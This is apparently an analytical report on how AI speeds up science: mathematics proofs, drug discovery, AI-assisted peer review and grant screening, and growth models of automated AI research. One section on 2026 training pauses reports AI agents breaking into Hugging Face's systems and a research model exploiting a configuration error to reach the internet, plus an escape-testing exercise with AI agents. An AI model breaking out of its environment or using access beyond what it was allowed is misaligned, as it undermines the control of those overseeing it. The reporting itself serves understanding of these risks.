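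The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one argument and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

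Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and told reporters he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

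Checking and explaining proofs is therefore likely to take much longer than producing them. If each of the 722 manuscripts took an expert two weeks, the total would be nearly 30 years of work. Hundreds of mathematicians could share this work, but only a few people understand some of the problems well enough to help. More complete Lean proofs would save them a lot of checking, but they would still have to work out why a result is true and how to use it elsewhere.

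Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the model's success rate from the release. The 372 groups are those the company considered significant enough to publish, and one group can contain several results. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, it's hard to tell whether the model can solve most problems of a certain kind or only the occasional easy one people had overlooked.

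It can also be hard to tell how much of the work was new. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said its model needed 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the 88 hours leave out some of the human work behind the solution.

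### Science as a whole

Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for effects of AI across the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify which of about 41 million publications used AI. According to Oettl's summary, scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers, received 4.8 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

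Scientists who adopt new methods early may be more ambitious, have more money or belong to larger teams, all of which would raise their output even without AI. In the AlphaFold study that matched researchers by their earlier careers, users published only 2.5% more papers. AlphaFold is a single tool, so the two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that much of the threefold difference in output comes from differences between the scientists rather than from AI itself.

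Hao and colleagues also found that research using AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between the scientists doing follow-up work. AI works best where there is plenty of data, and established topics have the most. If more scientists crowd into the same topics, more of their work will overlap, which would lower λ in the idea production function.

A narrowing of 4.6% is small next to the gains many people expect from AI, and it may not happen everywhere. Hill and Stein found in data on papers that AlphaFold moved biologists towards neglected proteins, while Mohnen and Gans found the opposite in data on experimental structures. Funders could also counteract the narrowing by paying for experiments where data are scarce.

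The table compares the tasks that AI has made faster with the gains measured so far.

| Field | Task AI sped up | Measured gain | Step that now limits progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | Predicting a protein's shape in seconds instead of finding it by experiment over months or years | 16% to 25% more papers on newly predicted proteins, relative to solved ones; no clear rise in early drug research | Learning what the proteins do in cells and in disease |
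| Medicines | Finding and designing a candidate, in 18 months instead of four to five years in one case | 75% success in Phase I at small companies; no clear gain in Phase II and no approved drug by October 2026 | Knowing which targets matter, and running clinical trials |
| Practical biology for beginners | Finding instructions and advice | None in completing the core sequence (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without) | Practical skill |
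| Materials | Proposing crystals and running repetitive experiments | No reliable measurement of new products | Making materials, identifying them and finding uses |
| Chip design | Arranging blocks, in hours instead of months | Wires 6.2% shorter in one processor, by Google's own figures | Choosing the overall design, and manufacturing |
| Mathematics | Producing proofs | 372 groups of claimed results, with about 42% of the main results formalised in Lean | Checking, explaining and using the results |
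| Natural sciences overall | Various tasks, mostly involving large amounts of data | Three times as many papers by AI users, much of it probably due to who adopts AI | Experiments and data in less-studied areas |

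## Automating the decisions that choose, fund and approve research

AI can now propose molecules, crystals and proofs faster than people can test or check them, so choosing which ones to pursue matters more. Laboratory heads decide which problems their teams will study, funders decide which teams get money, journals decide what to publish, and regulators decide which products companies may test, build or sell. Each decision can direct years of research, though it may take only weeks of work.

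A few organisations make many of these decisions. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, allocates more than £8 billion a year. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, the number of grants it funds has halved in seven years while applications have risen by more than 80%. An application is therefore less than a third as likely to succeed as it was seven years earlier. Companies also have to turn down more ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that employees working with AI come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

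### Faster stages and better choices

Suppose a new product needs 3 years of research, 5 years of testing and 2 years of approval, and one project in ten succeeds. AI could shorten one of these stages, or it could help people choose better projects.

| Change | Years to a finished product | Successes per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Research ten times faster | 7.3 | 10 |
| Approval twice as fast | 9 | 10 |
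| Better choice of projects | 10 | 20 |

If a country starts 100 such projects every year, faster research brings the first products 2.7 years sooner, but the number arriving each year stays at ten. With better choices, the first products still take ten years, but 20 then arrive each year, and the total overtakes that from faster research shortly before year 13. Faster research could also raise the yearly number, but only if companies used the savings to start more projects.

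A funder that accepts few proposals can gain a lot from weak predictions. Suppose 10% of proposals would succeed and the funder can afford the top 5%. If it chose at random, 10% of its projects would succeed. If its scores had a correlation of just 0.25 with eventual success (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), about 22% would succeed, assuming scores and success both follow bell curves. Doubling the rate again, to 44%, would take a correlation of about 0.56. AI could therefore improve a careless funder's choices much more easily than a good funder's.

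### Choosing the next experiment

Agrawal and colleagues expected judgment to remain hard for AI for about ten years. Several tests now measure one part of judgment, predicting what an experiment will show. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave a language-model system pairs of AI research ideas and asked which had worked better. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64% of the time and groups of five experts 49%, no better than guessing. The ideas came from published papers, which leave out most failures, and 45 pairs is a small sample.

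The natural sciences seem harder. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they thought they could answer from established principles, and about 5% on those they thought needed an experiment. The models' confidence was not a comparable guide to their accuracy. Experts can therefore skip experiments with predictable results, but a laboratory relying on a model wouldn't know which ones to skip.

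*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose a whole series of experiments. It used eight problems typical of AI research, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem. The expert or AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia chip.

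The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and, in the main test, supplied an exact way to score progress. Researchers usually have to work out both. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, roughly halved. The drop could be due to chance, and experts might also have done worse on this version, which they did not attempt. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but none of the experts'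 submissions did either, so the test may give too little time for original ideas.

Anthropic tested whether its AI model, Claude, could improve on individual decisions made in the company's own research. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher using Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed several versions of Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from the best November 2025 model were judged better 51% of the time, and those from the best April 2026 model were judged better 64% of the time.

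Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice was known to be poor, so the 64% win rate doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would win more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. It could still give a useful second opinion if researchers can tell when to follow it.

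### Reviewing papers

AI reviewers don't have to be perfect to compete with people, because human peer review is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the substance of reviews rather than whether reviewers agreed about acceptance. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Of the criticisms made by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, 60.0% passed, compared with 48.2% of those made by the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but its correct ones were more often significant.

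The AI reviewers had an advantage in this comparison because they were limited to five criticisms per paper and may have left out their weaker ones. Human reviewers averaged nearly nine. All 82 papers had been published, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI can spot papers that journals should reject.

*ReviewerToo* (2025) tested such verdicts on 1,963 submissions to another AI conference, ICLR. Its AI system predicted the final decision correctly 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The human reviewers had an advantage because they had helped to make those decisions. The AI was better at checking facts than at judging whether a method was new.

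Conferences have so far mostly used AI for advice. The AAAI-26 conference produced AI reviews alongside human ones for all 22,977 submissions to its main programme. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, though people who liked them may have been more likely to reply. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT made it easier for reviewers to express their views but did not save them time overall, because they had to check what it wrote.

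### Choosing grants and ventures

The evidence for AI is weaker in grant selection. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models' scores for 2,267 UK applications from 2023 with the original experts' scores. The best model's correlation with the average reviewer score was 0.26. Its average correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final funding panels was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between members. Panel members had seen the reviewers' scores, which probably helped them agree.

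The models were small enough to run offline, which kept the applications confidential, and they were given only two sections of each application. A larger model given the full application might agree more closely with the experts. But the correlation of 0.26 measures only agreement with experts, and Thelwall and colleagues had no data on what the projects later achieved, so it can't show how many successful projects AI would have picked.

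The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has gone further and used AI to screen real applications. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot. According to a summary of Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications in one round as unlikely to succeed. Human reviewers reinstated 46 of these and rejected the other 76. The foundation funded 34 of the 638 applications that went on to specialist review.

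Screening saved the specialists about 11% of their reviews but required quick human checks on 122 applications. If the 76 rejected applications had been as good as the rest, about four of them would have won funding. The rejected applications never reached specialist review, so no one can tell from these figures how many good projects the foundation lost.

Investors choose among new technologies too. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The campaigns were still running, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result. The 346 managers and three investors in the study reached at most 0.45. Combined human and AI predictions were no more accurate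 than the best model's.

This is a fairer test than most, but 30 projects is a small number, and the researchers identified the best of many models only after seeing the results. Raising money also shows that a project appeals to backers, not that its technology will work. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding outcome, the success of start-up founders. Most of the nine models tested beat the study's benchmarks for professional investors. But the outcomes were already known, and a model may have recognised some of the founders from its training data.

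### Reviewing drugs

The FDA also uses AI as an assistant. In May 2025 it introduced Elsa, a tool based on a language model. According to the FDA, more than 70% of staff had chosen to use it by the end of the year. The agency then added AI agents that can help with more complex work, including reviews of products before they go on sale.

The FDA says that some tasks that took reviewers two to three days now take six minutes, the law firm Fox Rothschild reports. If a year-long review included ten such tasks, one after another, the FDA would save about 25 working days, or a tenth of the year. The saving would be smaller if reviewers had to check Elsa's answers carefully. Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* describes early problems, such as Elsa naming agency leaders who had already left. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that a newer version works directly with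 the FDA's own data. This may reduce such mistakes.

Faster work on single tasks doesn't show whether the FDA approves better drugs or approves them sooner. Staff cuts could outweigh the time saved, and the agency missed several review deadlines in 2025. A useful test would compare reviewers' errors and speed on similar applications with and without AI.

### Herding, gaming and accountability

If many funders rely on similar AI, they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose each funder has an 80% chance of rejecting an unusual but excellent proposal. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 89%, but this falls to 20% if all ten follow the same model. Such shared rejections could add to the narrowing of research topics already found among scientists who use AI.

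Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI peer reviewers raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people. The three AI reviewers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so using AI from different companies may not make decisions much more varied. Funders could instead keep some human reviewers with unusual views, or choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold, as some already do.

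Applicants can also learn to write proposals that AI reviewers rate highly. Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu in Estonia, raised this concern when the Estonian Research Council began testing AI on past applications, according to ERR News' *Prorector*. Researchers already write with human reviewers in mind, but they can't test hundreds of drafts on them. With a widely available AI model, they could keep revising a draft until it received a high score.

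Applicants' own use of AI already makes selection harder. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System* reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, which funds business research, use generative AI to prepare bids. Writing a plausible bid now takes much less effort, but assessing one does not. UKRI plans to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards. Interviews take longer than reading bids but are much harder to fake.

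Moora also asked who would be responsible for a bad decision. Human experts have to declare conflicts of interest and can lose their reputations. A rejected applicant may also struggle to challenge a decision that AI influenced. The usual reply is that people keep the final say, as at "la Caixa" and UKRI, but that only helps if they examine the AI's advice. Reviewers at "la Caixa" seem to have done so, since they overturned 38% of the AI's proposed rejections.

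Accountability also matters because what counts as better selection depends on what the decision-maker wants. The White House is exploring AI that would flag research and other grants out of line with President Trump's priorities, according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez objected that such a system is not accountable to Congress. Budget director Russell Vought replied that agency officials would still make the decisions. An AI system that did exactly what officials asked could still slow technological progress if their aims were political.

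### Delays that AI cannot remove

Testing and approval take seven of the ten years in the example, and reading documents faster shortens only part of that. A trial that follows patients for a year takes a year however quickly AI analyses the data. The law may also require public consultation or a waiting period. EIG adds that ideas can spread slowly between firms after approval, and that large firms sometimes use political connections to hold back competitors.

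Choosing better projects avoids some of this waiting, because fewer years of testing go to projects that fail. Institutions can also remove some delays without AI. In a UK trial, grant applicants reviewed one another's applications, and a UK government report found that this saved about three months, making decisions 53% to 65% faster. Legal delays are harder to judge, because some exist to catch harmful products. Removing those might speed up progress in the short run but cause accidents that lead to stricter rules later.

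### The 2026 training pauses

In 2026, decisions by managers held back even the development of AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily stopped using its most advanced models for research that involved running code or tools with internet access. It said that meeting new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

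OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found flaws that OpenAI's engineers had not known about, and the engineers fixed them. AI did some of the work needed to restart training, but people decided when to stop and what counted as safe enough to continue.

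Anthropic slowed down without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the delay gives the company six extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and protect its models from theft. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes January as the earliest start date for training.

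Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any newly trained AI to research future models. The six-week delay is a one-off loss if training later continues at its old speed, but the 14-day wait applies to every new model. If Anthropic finished a model every 90 days and needed each one to develop the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. The true effect is probably smaller, because older models and human researchers can keep working during the wait.

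These cases don't show how much the pauses slowed progress. Both companies continued other research, and a more serious accident might have forced a longer stop. Rival companies could also keep training, which is one reason people have proposed coordinating the pace of AI. But if AI makes research faster, a pause of the same length delays more progress, so managers' decisions about when to stop and restart will matter more.

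## How progress in one technology speeds up others

The effect of speeding up a technology depends on which other technologies use it and whether their progress improves it in turn. When an AI company pauses training, biologists, engineers and chip designers have to wait longer for a better model, while a delayed video game holds up hardly anyone outside the games industry.

### General-purpose technologies

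Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, suggest that a few key technologies, which they call general-purpose technologies, drive whole eras of economic growth. Examples may include the steam engine, the electric motor, and, more recently, semiconductors and computers. These technologies have a lot of room to improve and are used in many industries, and their improvement makes R&D in those industries more productive.

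A general-purpose technology is widely used and also helps people invent other things. Almost every building has door hinges, but a better hinge rarely leads to other inventions. The electric motor helped engineers develop new ways to lay out a factory. Steam-powered factories had to line up their machines along a shared drive shaft, but once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange the machines around the flow of work.

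Progress can also flow back to the original technology. Each industry that finds a new use for it gives its makers more customers and more reason to improve it, and the improvement then helps every other user. For example, game players' spending funded the development of graphics processors that AI researchers later needed. But an industry earns nothing from the benefits it passes on to other users, so each tends to invest too little.

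The gains can also take a long time to arrive. In the model that Helpman and Trajtenberg describe in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall after a new general-purpose technology appears. Growth picks up only once firms have built enough of the equipment and methods that go with it. Weak productivity figures in AI's early years are therefore as consistent with large gains later as with small ones, because early figures would also be weak for a technology that never raised productivity much.

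### Inventions that help to make inventions

Some inventions change how people invent. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". American breeders had been fertilising corn plants with their own pollen to get ever more specialised varieties. They then learned to cross inbred lines systematically, which gave much more vigorous plants. Breeders could repeat the method to produce a new variety for each region's soil and climate.

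Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, apply this idea to AI. They point out that some methods of inventing are useful only in a narrow area. The Oncomouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer, changed biomedical research but was no use in unrelated work such as designing power stations. Optical lenses had a wider effect because they were used not only in spectacles but also in microscopes and telescopes, which opened up new fields of science. Digital computing is both a method of inventing and a general-purpose technology, and Cockburn and colleagues thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could be another.

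In a database of AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015, research on learning systems shifted sharply towards applications after 2009. This shows that researchers in many fields were trying out the technology, but papers and patents can't show whether those fields then advanced faster.

Cockburn and colleagues expected much less from robotics, which they thought would replace workers in production without changing innovation much. That now looks doubtful. If laboratory experiments are the slow step in biology and materials science, a robot that can do them reliably might speed up those fields more than another program that proposes molecules. Robots could also build the factories that make AI chips.

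### Which fields other fields build on

Economists can estimate a field's influence on others from patents, because a patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2024), Liu and Ma sorted more than 36 million patents from 1976 to 2020 into 131 technology classes and scored each class on its "innovation centrality". A class scores highly if other high-scoring classes cite it often.

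Suppose there were only two fields, chips and toys. Chip patents make 90% of their citations to chips and 10% to toys, while toy patents make 60% to chips and 40% to toys. A field's score is then the sum of what it receives from each field, weighted by that field's own score:

$$a_{chips} = 0.9\,a_{chips} + 0.6\,a_{toys}$$

This makes the score for chips six times the score for toys. If the scores are scaled to add up to 100%, chips get about 86% and toys 14%. In Liu and Ma's model, these are also the shares of research spending that would make the economy grow fastest in the long run. Toys still get a share because chip designers occasionally learn from them.

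The more patient a society is, the more of its research money it should put into central fields, whose benefits spread slowly through later inventions, rather than into whatever consumers want now. A country that mostly learns from foreign inventions has less reason to fund central fields itself. About 70% of the citations in US patents are to other US patents, while in China, South Korea and Germany the domestic share is well below half.

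Medical science, computing and semiconductors were among the most central fields. Liu and Ma calculated that the US was putting too little of its research into semiconductors, and that dividing its R&D in the best possible way would benefit Americans as much as a permanent 8% increase in consumption. The gain would be 5.6% in China and 4.1% in Germany. The calculation is based on how countries divided their research in 2010, long before the recent surge in spending on AI chips, so the US may since have corrected some of the imbalance.

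Liu and Ma tested whether citations between fields reflect a flow of knowledge or only show that the fields respond to the same events. They used changes in R&D tax rules, which make research cheaper in some fields than in others. When a field produced more patents because of these changes, the fields that cite it also produced more later, but the fields it cites did not. This is good evidence that knowledge flows from the cited field to the citing field. However, patents are a poor record of progress in software and mathematics, where people publish much of their work or keep it secret.

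A central field may also be hard for AI to speed up. Medical science scores highly, yet clinical trials limit how fast new treatments arrive. An AI application's effect on progress elsewhere depends on both how much it speeds up its own field and how much other fields gain from that.

### A model with four kinds of work

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these two questions in a growth model. The model covers four kinds of work: research on AI software, research on computer chips, research into better ways of producing everything else, and the production of goods and services. AI does a fraction of the tasks in each, and people do the rest.

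The supply of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar of chips provides, and how many dollars the economy spends on chips. AI can therefore increase its own supply through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI helps improve software and chips, so the same spending provides more AI labour. Milder versions of this loop already exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips run better chip-design tools. Google also used AlphaChip to lay out parts of the processors that train its AI. In the economic loop, AI raises output through general research and ordinary production, and the extra income pays for more chips and research.

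Diminishing returns work against both loops. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome them. With the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use, the condition is roughly:

$$1 \times f_{software} + 5 \times f_{chips} + 0.53 \times f_{general} + 1 \times f_{production} > 1$$

Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI performs in that kind of work. The easiest way to understand the condition is to follow a 1% increase in AI labour around the economy. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks everywhere:

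- In software research, 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by 0.2%, which makes software about 0.2% more efficient.
- In chip research, effort also rises by 0.2%, but chips improve by five times as much, or 1%.
- In general research, the extra 0.2% of effort eventually raises output by about 0.1%.
- In production, the extra AI labour eventually raises output by 0.2%.

The original 1% increase in AI labour leads to better software and chips, and to extra output that pays for more chips. Together, these add about another 1.5% to the supply of AI labour, and the next round adds even more. If AI did only 10% of the tasks, the first round would add 0.75%, the next about 0.56%, and so on until the total increase was about 4%. Growth would be faster than without AI, but it would not keep accelerating.

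This also explains why the last few percentage points of automation before the explosive threshold matter most. With 8% of tasks automated in all four kinds of work, each round adds 0.6% for every 1% gained in the round before, so an initial 1% increase eventually becomes 2.5%. With 12% automated, it becomes about 10%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the share needed to double the economy's long-run growth rate at 8%, which is most of the way to the explosive threshold of 13%.

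### Where the weights come from

Chip research has a weight of five even though chips were the clearest case of falling research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' study. Research productivity can fall while extra effort still brings strong returns. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, and each further doubling of density took only slightly more work than the last.

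Across the economy, each doubling of research effort came with only about 0.32 of a doubling in technology. Higher productivity also leads firms to invest in more equipment, which raises the effect on output from about 0.32 to 0.53 of a doubling if labour earns 60% of income. Production has a weight of one because equipment grows there too. If AI did all production tasks, 1% more AI labour and 1% more equipment would produce 1% more output.

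The weight for software is the least certain. A study of language models used by Davidson and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects estimates for other kinds of software. Each doubling of research effort came with 0.8 doublings of efficiency in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a method for planning the use of limited resources), about 1.4 in training image-recognition networks and 3.5 in general problem-solving programs. The paper also cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for AI software, after allowing for the computing power that experiments need. Software progress is therefore close to the line between accelerating by itself and fading.

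### How much automation it takes

The condition gives a different threshold for each combination of work that AI might take over. The table also shows what happens if the weight for chip research is below five.

| Where AI does the tasks | Share needed if the chip weight is 5 | If it is 3 | If it is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of work equally | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 25% | 29% |
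| Chip research only | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Software research only | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Production only | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| General research only | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

Chip research has a weight of five, so AI that did a fifth of it would bring the economy to the threshold with no other automation. AI that did every task in general research would not, because that field's weight is only 0.53. Davidson and colleagues write in their column that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. But based on the weights, the effect is five times that of automating a task in production, and nearly ten times that of automating one in general research.

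These results partly support Erdil and Barnett, who expect broad automation to matter more than automating R&D. In the model, automating a given share of production has a larger effect than automating the same share of general research. But Erdil and Barnett treat research as one activity, and different kinds of research have very different weights in the model. Research that makes AI labour cheaper leads directly to more research, while a better way of making cement leads to more research only by first raising incomes.

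In the model, if finance and games made up 10% of production tasks and AI did all of them, this would add 0.1 to the sum. AI that did just 2% of chip research would add as much and replace far fewer workers, since the chip industry's researchers are a tiny part of the labour force. Automating finance and games would save much more in wages and so earn more, but automating chip research would bring the economy closer to explosive growth for each worker replaced.

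### Is chip research really worth five times as much?

Chip research may not deserve such a large weight. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which included test equipment and materials. AI can supply thinking but not physical inputs such as clean rooms. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that if human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip R&D, doubling the thinking alone would lead to roughly three doublings of chip technology instead of five.

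Part of the improvement may have come from capital rather than research. Moore's law needed growing amounts of both, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each generation of chips has needed more expensive factories and machines. If better equipment accounted for half of the apparent return to research, chip research's weight would fall to 2.5, still the largest of the four, and the threshold for automating software and chip research together would rise from 17% to about 29%.

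The weight also describes the past, when there were still many ways to shrink a transistor. Some experts think the current approach to chips is nearing fundamental limits, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill lower their estimate for this reason. They also raise it, because better chips can be used to train more capable AI as well as to run more copies. After both adjustments, they still think the figure is comfortably above one. They describe their note as rough, and its adjustments are closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

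The ranking of chips above software is therefore less certain than their weights of five and one suggest. If the chip weight were halved to 2.5 and the software weight were 2, near the top of the cited range, automating either would help almost equally. If the chip weight were 2.5 but the software weight were 0.5, chips would still be five times as important.

It is also hard to measure f. A chip designer doesn't have a fixed list of equal tasks, and AI could write most of a laboratory's code while doing only a small part of its research. The model weights each task by its share of the work that determines results, so surveys of how often people use AI can't show whether a field has reached 17%.

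### Bottlenecks

The low thresholds also depend on the assumption that AI's work can make up for a shortage of human work fairly easily. Davidson and colleagues' main model combines tasks through a geometric mean, equivalent to θ = 0 in Benjamin Jones's terms. But Jones's evidence points to a θ of about −1, which corresponds to the harmonic mean.

The difference becomes large as AI labour accumulates. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in a field, and its output at those tasks keeps doubling while people's output stays the same. With the geometric mean, each doubling raises total research output by 15%. With the harmonic mean, the first doubling raises it by 11%, the second by 6% and the third by 3%. Under the harmonic mean, total output can never rise more than 25% above its starting level, because the tasks people do limit it.

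Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but they argue that AI can keep taking over new tasks, and that growth can still become explosive if it does so fast enough. In the same example, once AI gets ten times as much done at each of its tasks, it would have to perform about 71% of all tasks for another 1% increase in AI output to help as much as it did at the start. A field where AI's share of tasks stayed at 20% would cross the threshold in the simple model but then slow down.

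The answer is mathematically sound, but it makes the outcome depend on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work rather than on how much it does now. Jones and Tonetti, who are more sceptical, also found that fast enough automation could make growth explosive despite bottlenecks. The two groups therefore disagree less about the theory than about the speed of future automation. The 13% figure is best read as a measure of how strong the feedback loops could be if bottlenecks were mild, not as a threshold beyond which explosive growth is certain.

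### How soon growth could become explosive

In the column, Davidson and colleagues say that even after crossing the threshold, output could take many decades to approach infinity if the loops are only slightly stronger than diminishing returns.

Their simple simulation gives a much shorter time, reaching a singularity (the point at which the equations give infinite output) within six years. It starts from recent trends in AI progress and assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three kinds of work. The six-year result depends on full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, and the simulation leaves out bottlenecks.

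The condition shows how much the result depends on each assumption. Full automation of software contributes 1 to the sum, and 5% automation elsewhere contributes about 0.33, for a total of 1.33. Without the 5% automation of chip research, the total would be 1.08, barely above the threshold. If the weight for software were 0.5, the total would be 0.83, and growth would not become explosive. The six-year figure is a useful illustration of how fast the loops could run under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence about actual timing.

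Growth can accelerate for a while in the real world, even though nobody expects output to become infinite. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and had more ideas about how to grow it. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when families chose to have fewer children.

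Ord makes a more basic objection to models like Davidson and colleagues', which treat feedback as continuous, so that a slightly better AI immediately produces slightly faster research. He points out that someone has to finish designing a chip or training a model before anyone can use it. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. He proves that, however large the gains from each trip, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

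Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. However many doublings follow, they all fit within the first four years. But if each new generation of chips takes at least three months, computers would be 16 times as fast after 3 years and 9 months, and their speed would then double every three months without ever becoming infinite. That would still be an extraordinary sixteenfold improvement every year. Ord argues that growth can accelerate for years and then settle at a high but steady rate, and he thinks this is more likely than a true singularity.

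Generation times in Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around an AI model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Work on chips, which has the largest weight in Davidson and colleagues' condition, therefore has some of the longest generation times.

This changes which application matters most over a given period. If a new generation of chips takes three years and doubles performance, chips improve by 26% a year. If a new training method arrives every three months and improves efficiency by 10%, software improves by 46% a year. Over a few years, automating software research could speed up other technologies more than automating chip research, even with a much smaller weight. Over decades, chip research could matter more, because software gains may run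 out sooner and every later program would benefit from the better chips.

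## AI that does AI research

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and improve how they train new models. Many people expect this to become AI's most important application, because a better AI researcher could help build an even better one, and the resulting AI could speed up work in other fields. The two main doubts are that improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and that an AI that excels at AI research may be of little help to a chemist.

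### Good's argument

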